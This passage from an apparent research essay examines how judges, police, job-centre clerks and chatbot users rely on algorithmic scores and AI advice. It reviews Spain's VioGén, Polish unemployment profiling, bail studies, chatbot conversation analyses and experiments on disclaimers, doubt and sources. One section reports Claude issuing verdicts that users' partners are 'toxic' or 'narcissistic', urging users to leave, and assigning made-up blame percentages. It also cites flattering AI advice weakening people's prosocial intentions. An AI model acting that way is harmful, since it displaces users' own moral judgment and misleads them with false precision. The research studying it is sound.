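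The participants were also not judges or loan officers, and they knew that no real defendant or applicant would suffer from their decisions. Professionals may respond differently. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

### A trial with a real judge

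Imai and colleagues tested the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decided whether arrested people could go free on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or had to deposit cash. Court staff gave the judge the PSA scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people.

The recommendation came from a formula that combined the scores with other considerations, including how much misbehaviour the county would tolerate. In an earlier draft, Imai and colleagues coded the recommendation as a signature bond if both scores were 4 or below and there was no warning about violence. They coded it as a large cash bond if either score was 6 or there was a warning, and as a small cash bond otherwise. A county that tolerated less misbehaviour could move these cutoffs without changing any prediction.

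Seeing the PSA had little overall effect on how often the judge required cash, which was 25.6 percent of cases with it and 25.2 percent without it. The PSA may have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men who seemed risky. The judge required cash from 33 of 204 women with the PSA and 41 of 196 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out that only one judge took part and saw the PSA scores in only some cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore information that is missing half the time. The PSA could therefore have a larger effect in a court that uses it for every case.

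To evaluate the recommendations themselves, Imai and colleagues had to put a cost on each kind of mistake. They called the cost of a bad outcome, such as a new crime, c0, and the cost of an unnecessarily harsh decision c1. They also gave a decision one point of credit if it prevented the bad outcome. With only two options, requiring cash is better if

(1 + c0) × (chance that cash prevents the outcome) > c1 × (chance that the person is safe without it)

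This is the earlier rule with 1 + c0 in place of b and c1 in place of a, except that it leaves out people who would misbehave whatever the judge decided. For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67 percent of people were safe, 20 percent would miss court in any case, and a large enough cash bond would make the other 13 percent appear. If we assume for simplicity that any cash bond would work for this last group, and c1 is 1, requiring cash from everyone is worthwhile only if c0 is above about 4.2. The researchers calculated this separately for each person, using factors such as age and criminal record.

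Imai and colleagues considered a range of costs rather than a single pair, and the earlier draft plots the results for c0 from 0 to 10 and c1 from 0 to 3. Unless a bad outcome was much more costly than needless harshness, a signature bond was best for the vast majority of people, including most of those for whom the formula recommended cash. They therefore concluded that the recommendations might be too severe, but someone who considered a new crime costly enough would reach a different verdict from the same data.

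The estimates are also uncertain, because nobody can observe how a person who had to deposit cash would have behaved without that requirement. The judge sometimes heard about a defendant's job or family, which the data did not include. The team tested how much such missing information might matter and found largely similar results.

A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), avoids some of these assumptions. They found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes. Following the recommendation every time would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. Their main comparison counts needless cash bail and a wrong release as equally bad, and they state that which system is better depends on how much weight each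 error is given.

### Hidden and stated choices

Defenders of risk scores can reply that judges have always made these value choices. A judge without a score also detains some people and releases others at similar risk, but nobody can see where the judge draws the line, and it may differ between defendants or change from day to day. If a tool recommends detention above a probability of 0.2, the public can work out that it treats a wrong release as four times as bad as a needless detention. Voters can object to that ratio, and legislators can change it. This is a good argument for stating the threshold, but a cutoff such as "5 out of 6" is not enough.

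To recover the ratio from a cutoff, people need to know the probability of the predicted outcome at that score. If a fifth of those who score 5 offend when released, a cutoff at 5 implies a ratio of about four to one. If half do, it implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Whoever runs the tool must therefore publish how often people with each score had the predicted outcome, using recent local data. They must also define that outcome precisely, because a missed court date and a violent crime do very different amounts of harm.

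The authorities should also publish how many mistakes of each kind occur at the chosen threshold and at the thresholds just above and below it, with separate counts for groups such as Black and white defendants. Without these figures, nobody can tell what a stricter or more lenient threshold would have changed. They should also state who chose the threshold and what decision it was meant for, so that a court does not unknowingly adopt a cutoff designed for police protection.

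For inputs such as jealousy, the public needs to see the questions, the points and the instructions officers follow. The EPV's designers published the questions and error rates, which let Valdivia and colleagues challenge the cutoff. But García received only a result. To dispute a score in court, the judge and both parties need to see the individual answers, including which ones are missing.

A published threshold can also differ from the one officials apply in practice. Green and Chen's participants became stricter about loans although no rule required it, and they did not report giving risk more importance. To detect such a shift, a government would need to compare decisions about people at similar risk before and after it introduced a score. Records of departures from the score would also help, but the Basque police do not count how often they raise a rating.

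Even a well-documented threshold applies one ratio to everyone, although detention harms some people more than others. Suppose a tool treats an offence by a released defendant as four times as harmful as a needless detention (b = 4a), and recommends detaining a defendant with a 30 percent risk who is the only carer for a disabled parent. If this doubles the harm of a needless detention, the threshold for that person rises from 20 percent to about 33 percent. A judge who then orders release departs from the recommendation while accepting both the tool's prediction and the weight it gives to an offence.

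## Reliance recorded outside the laboratory

Police officers, job-centre clerks and judges use algorithmic scores in their decisions, and some records show how often they depart from those scores. The rates vary widely. Spanish police have rarely changed the risk score of a woman who reports a violent partner. In one American city, judges overrode an algorithm in more than half of the cases where it recommended detention. Records of chatbot use are harder to interpret because they don't show what users do after the conversation ends.

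### Risk scores for victims of violence in Spain

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used a system called VioGén to judge how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. An officer interviews the woman, consults witnesses and police records, and answers 35 questions about matters such as weapons, jealousy and money problems. A formula adds up the weighted answers and assigns the case one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Police mainly make follow-up calls at the lower levels and guard the woman around the clock at the highest.

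Officers are said to accept the score in about 95 percent of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, traces this figure to a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. Officials gave *The New York Times* the same figure in 2024, according to an investigation that The Star reprinted, but they may have had newer data or repeated the old number. The ministry has revised the questionnaire since 2014, so the true rate may have changed.

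The rules also raise the acceptance rate. According to Eticas, officers can increase a score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score exaggerates the danger must keep it, and the case then looks like agreement. However, this can't explain most of the 95 percent, because few scores were high enough to seem exaggerated. In 2015, 94 percent of active cases had a negligible or low score, and officers could have raised any of them.

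Officers can also influence a score without overriding it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can raise the score by answering yes to a question about jealousy when the answer is uncertain. The acceptance rate doesn't show this. Like any agreement rate, it also includes officers who would have reached the same view alone.

Whether officers accept too many scores depends on how accurate the tool is compared with them. AlgorithmWatch reports that VioGén's developers put its "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8 in a 2017 study. This is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who suffers another attack has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. At 0.7, the tool would rank three in ten such pairs wrongly. Officers might do better or worse than that depending on their experience and how much time they have to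 investigate, but the published figures do not compare the tool with unaided officers.

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry refused to release their scores, so the *Times* analysed a judicial agency's reports for 2010 to 2022, which contained the scores of 98 of these women. According to *The Star*, 55 of the 98 had scores of negligible or low risk.

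The scores may still have been useful. More than 80 percent of the women in the system had negligible or low scores, so roughly 80 of the 98 victims would have had scores that low if the scores were unrelated to risk. Women with higher scores also received more protection, which may have prevented some killings and made the tool look less accurate than it was. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

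In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to measure the risk adequately and protect her. A judge is supposed to check the police assessment, but here the judge and the police relied on the same score, so their opinions were not independent.

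The score also contains a decision about resources. According to Eticas, the designers used three criteria to set the boundaries between classes in an earlier version: few women at real risk should fall into the lowest class, most grave cases should fall into the upper ones, and the size of each class should match the resources available for protection. A "low" score therefore partly reflects how many patrols the police can provide. An officer who treats it as purely a measure of danger also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a judgment about how to share protection among women.

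In January 2025 the Spanish government announced an updated system, VioGén 2. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the new system can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and police must enter more information about her. The extra information should make the scores more accurate and therefore more reasonable to accept. Removing the "no risk" label may make officers less complacent, but they could come to treat "low" the same way. Neither change gives officers more time to question a score that seems wrong.

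### Profiles of the unemployed in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Jędrzej Niklas's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (HIIG, 2018) reports that it used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and knowledge of languages. Each was worth 0 to 8 points. The total determined a person's profile, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. The first profile covered 2 percent of the unemployed, the second 65 percent and the third 33 percent.

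The government intended the tool to advise clerks, who would make the final decision, but many clerks let the computer decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. The rules made it difficult to change a profile after the computer had assigned it.

A count of overrides could easily miss clerks who adjusted profiles. Many of the questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. A clerk who wanted someone to qualify for a training course could choose answers that led to a suitable profile, and the record would show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry also advised clerks to hide the questionnaire from clients. The ministry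 presented this as protection against abuse, but clients who can't see the possible answers can't point out that the clerk has picked the wrong one.

The algorithm was not good enough to justify much deference. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that it failed basic methodological standards. Its data about the unemployed were unreliable, and its designers had misapplied a psychometric model. They had also fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses.

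Even a well-built algorithm would have left a value judgment for someone to make. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that before the reform about 90 percent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority. But in 2011 fewer than 13 percent of the registered unemployed received a place on an active labour market programme, such as training. Somebody had to decide whom to leave out, and no measurement could settle whether places should go to those with the greatest need or those most likely to find work. Before 2014 clerks largely made this choice. The profile then determined part of it, and a clerk could tell a disappointed applicant that the computer had assigned the profile.

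Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur also compared the algorithm with the law it was meant to apply, and found differences that turning the law into code did not require. Many of these came from decisions that the ministry and the employment services, rather than programmers, had made out of public view, so clerks who deferred to the computer were partly deferring to officials in Warsaw. A later government withdrew the tool after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that it violated data protection standards.

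### Bail judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The 62 judges received a report on each defendant with separate scores, from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation of detention, and any lower score led to a recommendation of release, often with conditions. Judges could depart from the recommendation in either direction, for any reason.

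| Recommendation | Share of cases | Cases where the judge overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detention | 16% | 54% |
| All cases | 100% | 18% |

The judges usually agreed with recommendations to release but rejected most recommendations to detain. Release recommendations were much more common, however, so out of every 100 cases the judges overrode about ten recommendations to release and eight or nine to detain. Some of the harsher decisions may have followed the advice of pretrial services staff, who recommended overriding the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

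The algorithm influenced the judges even though they often overrode it. The share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that cutoff are much alike, so this drop is better evidence of influence than the agreement rate. But the displayed score for new arrests also rises from 5 to 6 at the cutoff, so the drop may be due to the score, the recommendation or both.

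Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can affect judges independently of the information in the score, because it protects them from blame. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10 percent chance of offending and would like to release him, but fears the headlines if he does offend. A recommendation to release him can sway the judge without changing that estimate, because the judge could later say that the official tool supported the decision. Such a judge would follow the tool whether or not it seemed more likely to be right.

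Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released people more than half the time when the tool recommended detention. A judge who does this has less protection from blame than one with no tool, so avoiding blame can't be these judges' only concern.

Judges may override an algorithm for two reasons. One judge might accept its ranking of defendants but want to release more of them, which is a value judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Another might think the algorithm is wrong about who is dangerous, which is a disagreement about facts. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

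Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or reoffended, the judge predicted less accurately than the algorithm. Leniency can't explain the difference because the number released is the same.

The comparison requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For each score cutoff, the researchers looked at how misconduct varied with the share of low-scoring defendants that judges released. They then extended this pattern to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released every low-scoring defendant.

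By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, at the same release rates. Nearly 70 percent of the judges chose no better than at random when they overrode the algorithm. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for similar-looking defendants.

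The better judges apparently made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, even though that arrest has almost no bearing on the next defendant.

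On the quantitative question of who would miss court or offend, most of these judges relied too little on the algorithm, so frequent overrides do not prove good judgment. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar 2018 result from Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a tool's recommendations hired worse employees.

The standard suits this court because the law allows its judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It would be less fair where judges may pursue other aims. For example, a judge who releases a parent with a fairly high score instead of a safer defendant without children will do worse on this measure, even if the choice is humane. The researchers found similar results for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes when they examined each separately, and within groups of defendants, so a preference for certain kinds of defendant probably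 does not explain most of the gap.

### Why officials respond differently

| | VioGén | Polish profiling | Mid-Atlantic bail court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the tool | About 5% of cases (2014) | Varied between clerks | 18% of cases |
| Changes officials could make | Upwards only | Difficult after the profile was assigned | Either way, for any reason |
| Signs of time pressure | Over 100 victims per officer in some places | 863 clients per career counsellor in 2014 | Hearings usually under five minutes |

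The difference between the Spanish police and the American judges is smaller when similar decisions are compared. Judges overrode the algorithm most often, in 54 percent of cases, when it recommended detention. The police had no equivalent option because they could raise VioGén's score but not lower it. The fairest comparison is therefore with judges who detained someone the algorithm would have released. Judges did this in 12 percent of cases where the algorithm recommended release, and police raised VioGén's score in about 5 percent of cases.

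Workload probably explains part of the difference. Eticas cites 2020 research that found Spanish officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their work. Polish career counsellors have 863 clients each, according to the OECD, which leaves about two hours a year per client if a counsellor works 1,700 hours. But the American judges also worked quickly, generally deciding from the written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and they still overrode the algorithm in nearly a fifth of cases.

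The consequences of disagreeing may matter more than the time it takes. An officer who raises a VioGén score commits the force to extra protection. A commander in Seville told the *Times* that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. A bail judge who detains a defendant uses a cell that another agency has to provide, and releasing a defendant takes few of the court's resources at the time.

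The officials also differ in what information they have that the tool does not use. Spanish officers enter the answers themselves, so they may assume that the score already includes everything they learned from the victim. Judges receive a report that also lists facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, which gives them an obvious reason to disagree. This extra information made most judges' decisions worse, but it may still have made them more confident.

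Professional standing could have a similar effect. Judges are used to deciding alone, and the law gave these judges the final decision. Logg and colleagues also found in their experiments that national security professionals used advice less than the public did. But the Seville judge who cited VioGén's score had the same kind of authority, so professional standing does not by itself make an official independent of a score.

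Accountability can increase or reduce deference to an algorithm. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report about VioGén, told the *Times* that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". An officer who keeps a low score can blame the system if the woman is attacked again. If officers had to explain in writing why they accepted a score as well as why they changed it, accepting it would protect them less from blame.

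None of these explanations has been tested in isolation, because the three settings differ in nearly every respect. But all three tools turned a decision involving values into a number or category. Officials still responded very differently, even within the same court or job-centre system, so a numerical score is evidently not enough to make them defer.

### Handing value judgments to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for ones in which people seemed to hand over their judgment. They relied on conversations because chatbot users have no official form for recording overrides. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

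To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest for several risks, including "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users delegate moral judgments to the AI and its values could replace theirs. The table combines the definitions with the frequencies that Anthropic published.

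| Level | What happens in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps authority | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI, for example by trusting only its ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |

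Together, the three levels cover about 2 percent of conversations. The severe level is rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe ones.

In the moderate and severe conversations, judgments of people's character were the most common problem. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude described partners as "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. Most users had asked for a verdict, and few objected to it.

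In some conversations, Claude divided the blame for a conflict in percentages. Assigning a neighbour 70 percent of the blame for a quarrel is no better founded than an integrity score of 73.4. Sharma and colleagues list "false precision", meaning unjustified detail about things nobody can know, as the second most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs about reality. They did not compare verdicts with and without numbers, so the percentages may not have influenced whether users accepted the blame Claude assigned.

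The published rates by topic are not specific to value judgments, because they count conversations rated moderate or severe for at least one of three risks. Besides the risk involving value judgments, these are adopting false beliefs and handing over personal decisions, such as what to write to a former partner. The rate was about 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent each for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development. A chart that Anthropic published shows slightly higher rates for the first three topics, including 9.5 percent for relationships.

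These rates can't show that people defer more on personal questions than on technical ones, because the method screened out purely technical conversations and its scale for delegated decisions counts help with technical tasks as no risk. A programmer who pastes Claude's code into a bank's payment system without reading it has relied on the AI completely, but would normally add nothing to these figures.

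The ratings also measure the potential for harm, since a user who asks for a verdict may ignore it or may already have agreed with it. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for signs, such as expressions of regret, that users had adopted judgments or taken actions that did not fit their own values. They found no such signs for value judgments in the main sample. For actions, they found them in 0.018 percent of conversations. Some of those users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and then said things like "it wasn't me". Looking for regret can miss cases, because someone who has adopted a chatbot's low opinion of a friend may never notice, or may not return to the conversation to say so.

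The rate for severe cases is sensitive to errors in the ratings. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by this standard a "moderate" rating counts as a match for a "severe" one. About ten conversations were rated moderate for every one rated severe, so if 5 percent of the moderate ones were actually severe, the severe rate would rise by half. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether many people sometimes ask for a moral verdict or a few people ask every day.

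A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations suggests that many people like this kind of answer. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three risks received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgment against their own values. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but a company that judges its chatbot by immediate approval could easily miss later regrets.

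In the same sample, moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have grown more willing to hand over judgment, or more comfortable discussing personal problems. The kind of person who leaves feedback may also have changed.

### Following and questioning the answers

Researchers can learn more about what happens after a conversation by asking users. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and then reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. These reports are closer to real life than judgments about hypothetical dilemmas.

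These reports can include people who already meant to do what the AI advised. The three subjects also mix mostly factual questions, such as whether knee pain needs a scan, with value judgments, such as whether to move abroad for a job and leave elderly parents behind.

People can also follow advice that doesn't benefit them. According to *Tailored to you*, experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that flattering AI advice can weaken people's intentions to help others or make amends with them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such advice can affect people's satisfaction with their social lives.

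Conversation records can show whether users question an answer before moving on. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed English-language conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message addressed it. An AI model classified each message as accepting the answer, checking it (for example, by asking for a source) or challenging it.

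Users checked or challenged 28.7 percent of the answers and appeared to accept the other 71.3 percent. Some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, and others may have had no reason to doubt it. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so the figures don't measure how much of this acceptance was unwarranted.

Users often had little to check. The chatbots referred to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9 percent of these answers but included a written web address in only 1.3 percent. The first figure may be too high, because about a third of the answers in a small audit contained no genuine reference. Exporting the conversations may also have removed some links. When a chatbot mentions "official guidance" without a link, the user has to find the guidance or trust the answer without checking it.

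Users were slightly more likely to check or challenge answers that appealed to authority, after the researchers accounted for topic, length and other differences. This does not show that these appeals make people suspicious, since chatbots may use more of them on disputed subjects.

Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, Biswas and Lin singled out the 10 percent with the most scrutiny, in which users questioned about 70 percent or more of the answers. These made up 14.0 percent of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, 12.4 percent of those that began with a search for information, and 5.2 percent of those about writing.

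Technical help is not near the bottom of this list, as it should be if a technical subject were enough to make people defer. But users often test technical answers without trying to be sceptical. Someone who runs the chatbot's code and sees an error message will naturally come back to complain, whereas nothing similar alerts them to a poor opening sentence in a cover letter. The difference may reflect how quickly mistakes come to light. This would fit the experiment by Shaw and Nave, in which people who were paid for accuracy and told the right answers rejected more of the chatbot's errors.

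The study had no separate category for value questions, so it can't show whether people question moral advice less often. The rarity of objections in the Claude conversations doesn't show this either, because Sharma and colleagues selected conversations in which users seemed to be leaving moral judgments to the AI. People who argued with its verdicts were less likely to be included.

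## Safeguards that reduce unwarranted reliance

A safeguard against unwarranted reliance should help people reject an AI's bad advice while still accepting its good advice. Merely reducing reliance can make people's decisions worse. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on people's concern for how others see them, participants in the treatment group followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others did. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, yet they replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25 percent of the time.

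Greater reliance can also look like better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice on 75 percent of trials. Displays with explanations and separate advice for each type of data raised the share of good decisions about whether to follow the AI from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The share rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was usually right, but they did not get better at spotting its errors. Across all the displays, they accepted about 72 percent of the correct advice and 61 percent of the incorrect advice.

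The gap between those two shares, 11 percentage points here, is a better measure of a safeguard than either share alone. A safeguard that lowers both by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged, so it helps when the AI is usually wrong but does harm when the AI is usually right.

### Disclaimers, highlighted doubt and missing answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three safeguards in an experiment with 400 Americans. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, using photographs. After a first answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and randomly chose which to show.

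One group saw the plain advice with an explanation. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model had generated with the lowest confidence. The fourth group got an "implicit" answer, which gave reasons for one option without naming it or left out the last step of the calculation. The table shows how often people changed their first answer on the logic questions to follow advice that contradicted it.

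| Form of the advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced the acceptance of bad advice, but people also seemed to accept less of the good advice. If we take the figures at face value and count both kinds of mistake equally, highlighting is worth using only if fewer than about 56 percent of the answers people initially disagree with are good. The limit for implicit answers is about 70 percent, so neither would suit a system that is right in nine out of ten disagreements.

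For the jar estimates, no safeguard significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance. When the researchers counted any move towards the advice as acceptance, people with the plain version accepted 91 percent of the good advice and 85 percent of the bad. When the final sum was left out, the figures were 67 and 57 percent. Many people apparently ignored the advice rather than finish the calculation, and those who used it needed time. Relative to the time spent on their first estimate, this group spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the plain-version group.

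The disclaimer looks like the best of the three, since it took little extra time and was the only one to improve the balance significantly on the logic questions. But this result needs replication, because it rests on two questions and the researchers made twelve such comparisons, so one could easily reach significance by chance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review similar research and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cite, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

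Warnings about particular weaknesses seem more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues, who told people where an AI tended to fail. In three kinds of task, these people detected errors better and relied on the AI more appropriately. For example, a user who is warned that a model often misreads tables knows to check answers based on tables.

Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. A user's confidence is therefore a poor sign that a safeguard has worked.

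### Expressions of doubt

A chatbot can also say that it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI that was right on four of the questions. In one group, some of the AI's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, some began with impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Another group had no AI and mostly searched the internet. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

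| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI (same questions) | 77.9% | 64.7% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people resisted its errors better, and their accuracy did not visibly fall on the questions it got right. They did not take significantly longer to finish the task, but they were less willing to trust the system in future. Even with this safeguard, they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

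In this experiment, the system expressed doubt about right answers as well as wrong ones. Within the impersonal group, accuracy was higher when the system doubted a wrong answer (48.0 percent, up from 32.8) and lower when it doubted a right one (83.1 percent, down from 94.8). A system that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong should therefore do better, and one that hedged every answer might do worse.

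Wording also strongly affects reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent of the time and on answers that began "I'm pretty confident it's" 84 percent of the time, although few speakers would intend such a difference. A developer who wants a phrase to convey a 70 percent chance of being right has to test how users interpret it.

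In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence level helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. However, people interpret confidence percentages differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

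Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about caring for a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Labels marking answers as high or low confidence had small effects. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Correct answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned them regardless of whether the answers were right. The labels had similar effects on the calculation and the other topics. But the experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, not whether people would have acted on the answer.

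### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources let people check an answer without trusting the AI's own account of its reliability. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered eight factual questions with two options each. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help. An AI called Theta answered half of them correctly, and its replies included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

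| Theta's reply | Correct answers when Theta was right | Correct answers when Theta was wrong | Minutes spent when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

Explanations made people follow Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped them resist wrong answers, but people took about half a minute longer per question. Sources also seemed to help when Theta was right, but that may be due to chance.

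The best version depends on how accurate the AI is, so a design that looks safest in a test with many AI errors may be the wrong one for an accurate system. If people behaved as they did in this test, sources alone would produce more correct answers than sources with an explanation only if the AI were right less than about 57 percent of the time. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, people would answer correctly about 69 percent of the time with sources alone and about 74 percent with sources and an explanation.

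Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were to begin with.

A few of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People gave the right answer 30.3 percent of the time after an inconsistent explanation and 16.7 percent after a consistent one. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and only three questions had them, but the result suggests a simple safeguard in which a program compares an answer with the figures in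 its explanation and could point out a mismatch that most readers miss.

Sources can also mislead experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians dermatology questions. They answered, saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 percent otherwise.

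Physicians were also less likely to resist the AI's errors when a citation seemed to support its answer. When they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The citations may not explain the whole difference, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged them more generously. A link shows only that a source exists, so someone still has to check that it supports the claim.

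### Answering first and adjusting to trust

Several researchers have proposed having people answer before they see the AI's advice. Bo and colleagues could not test this because all their participants answered first. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites 2021 experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that designs that make people stop and think reduce over-reliance. One of those designs required people to answer first. Users tend not to like such designs, according to *Is That Clear?* (2026).

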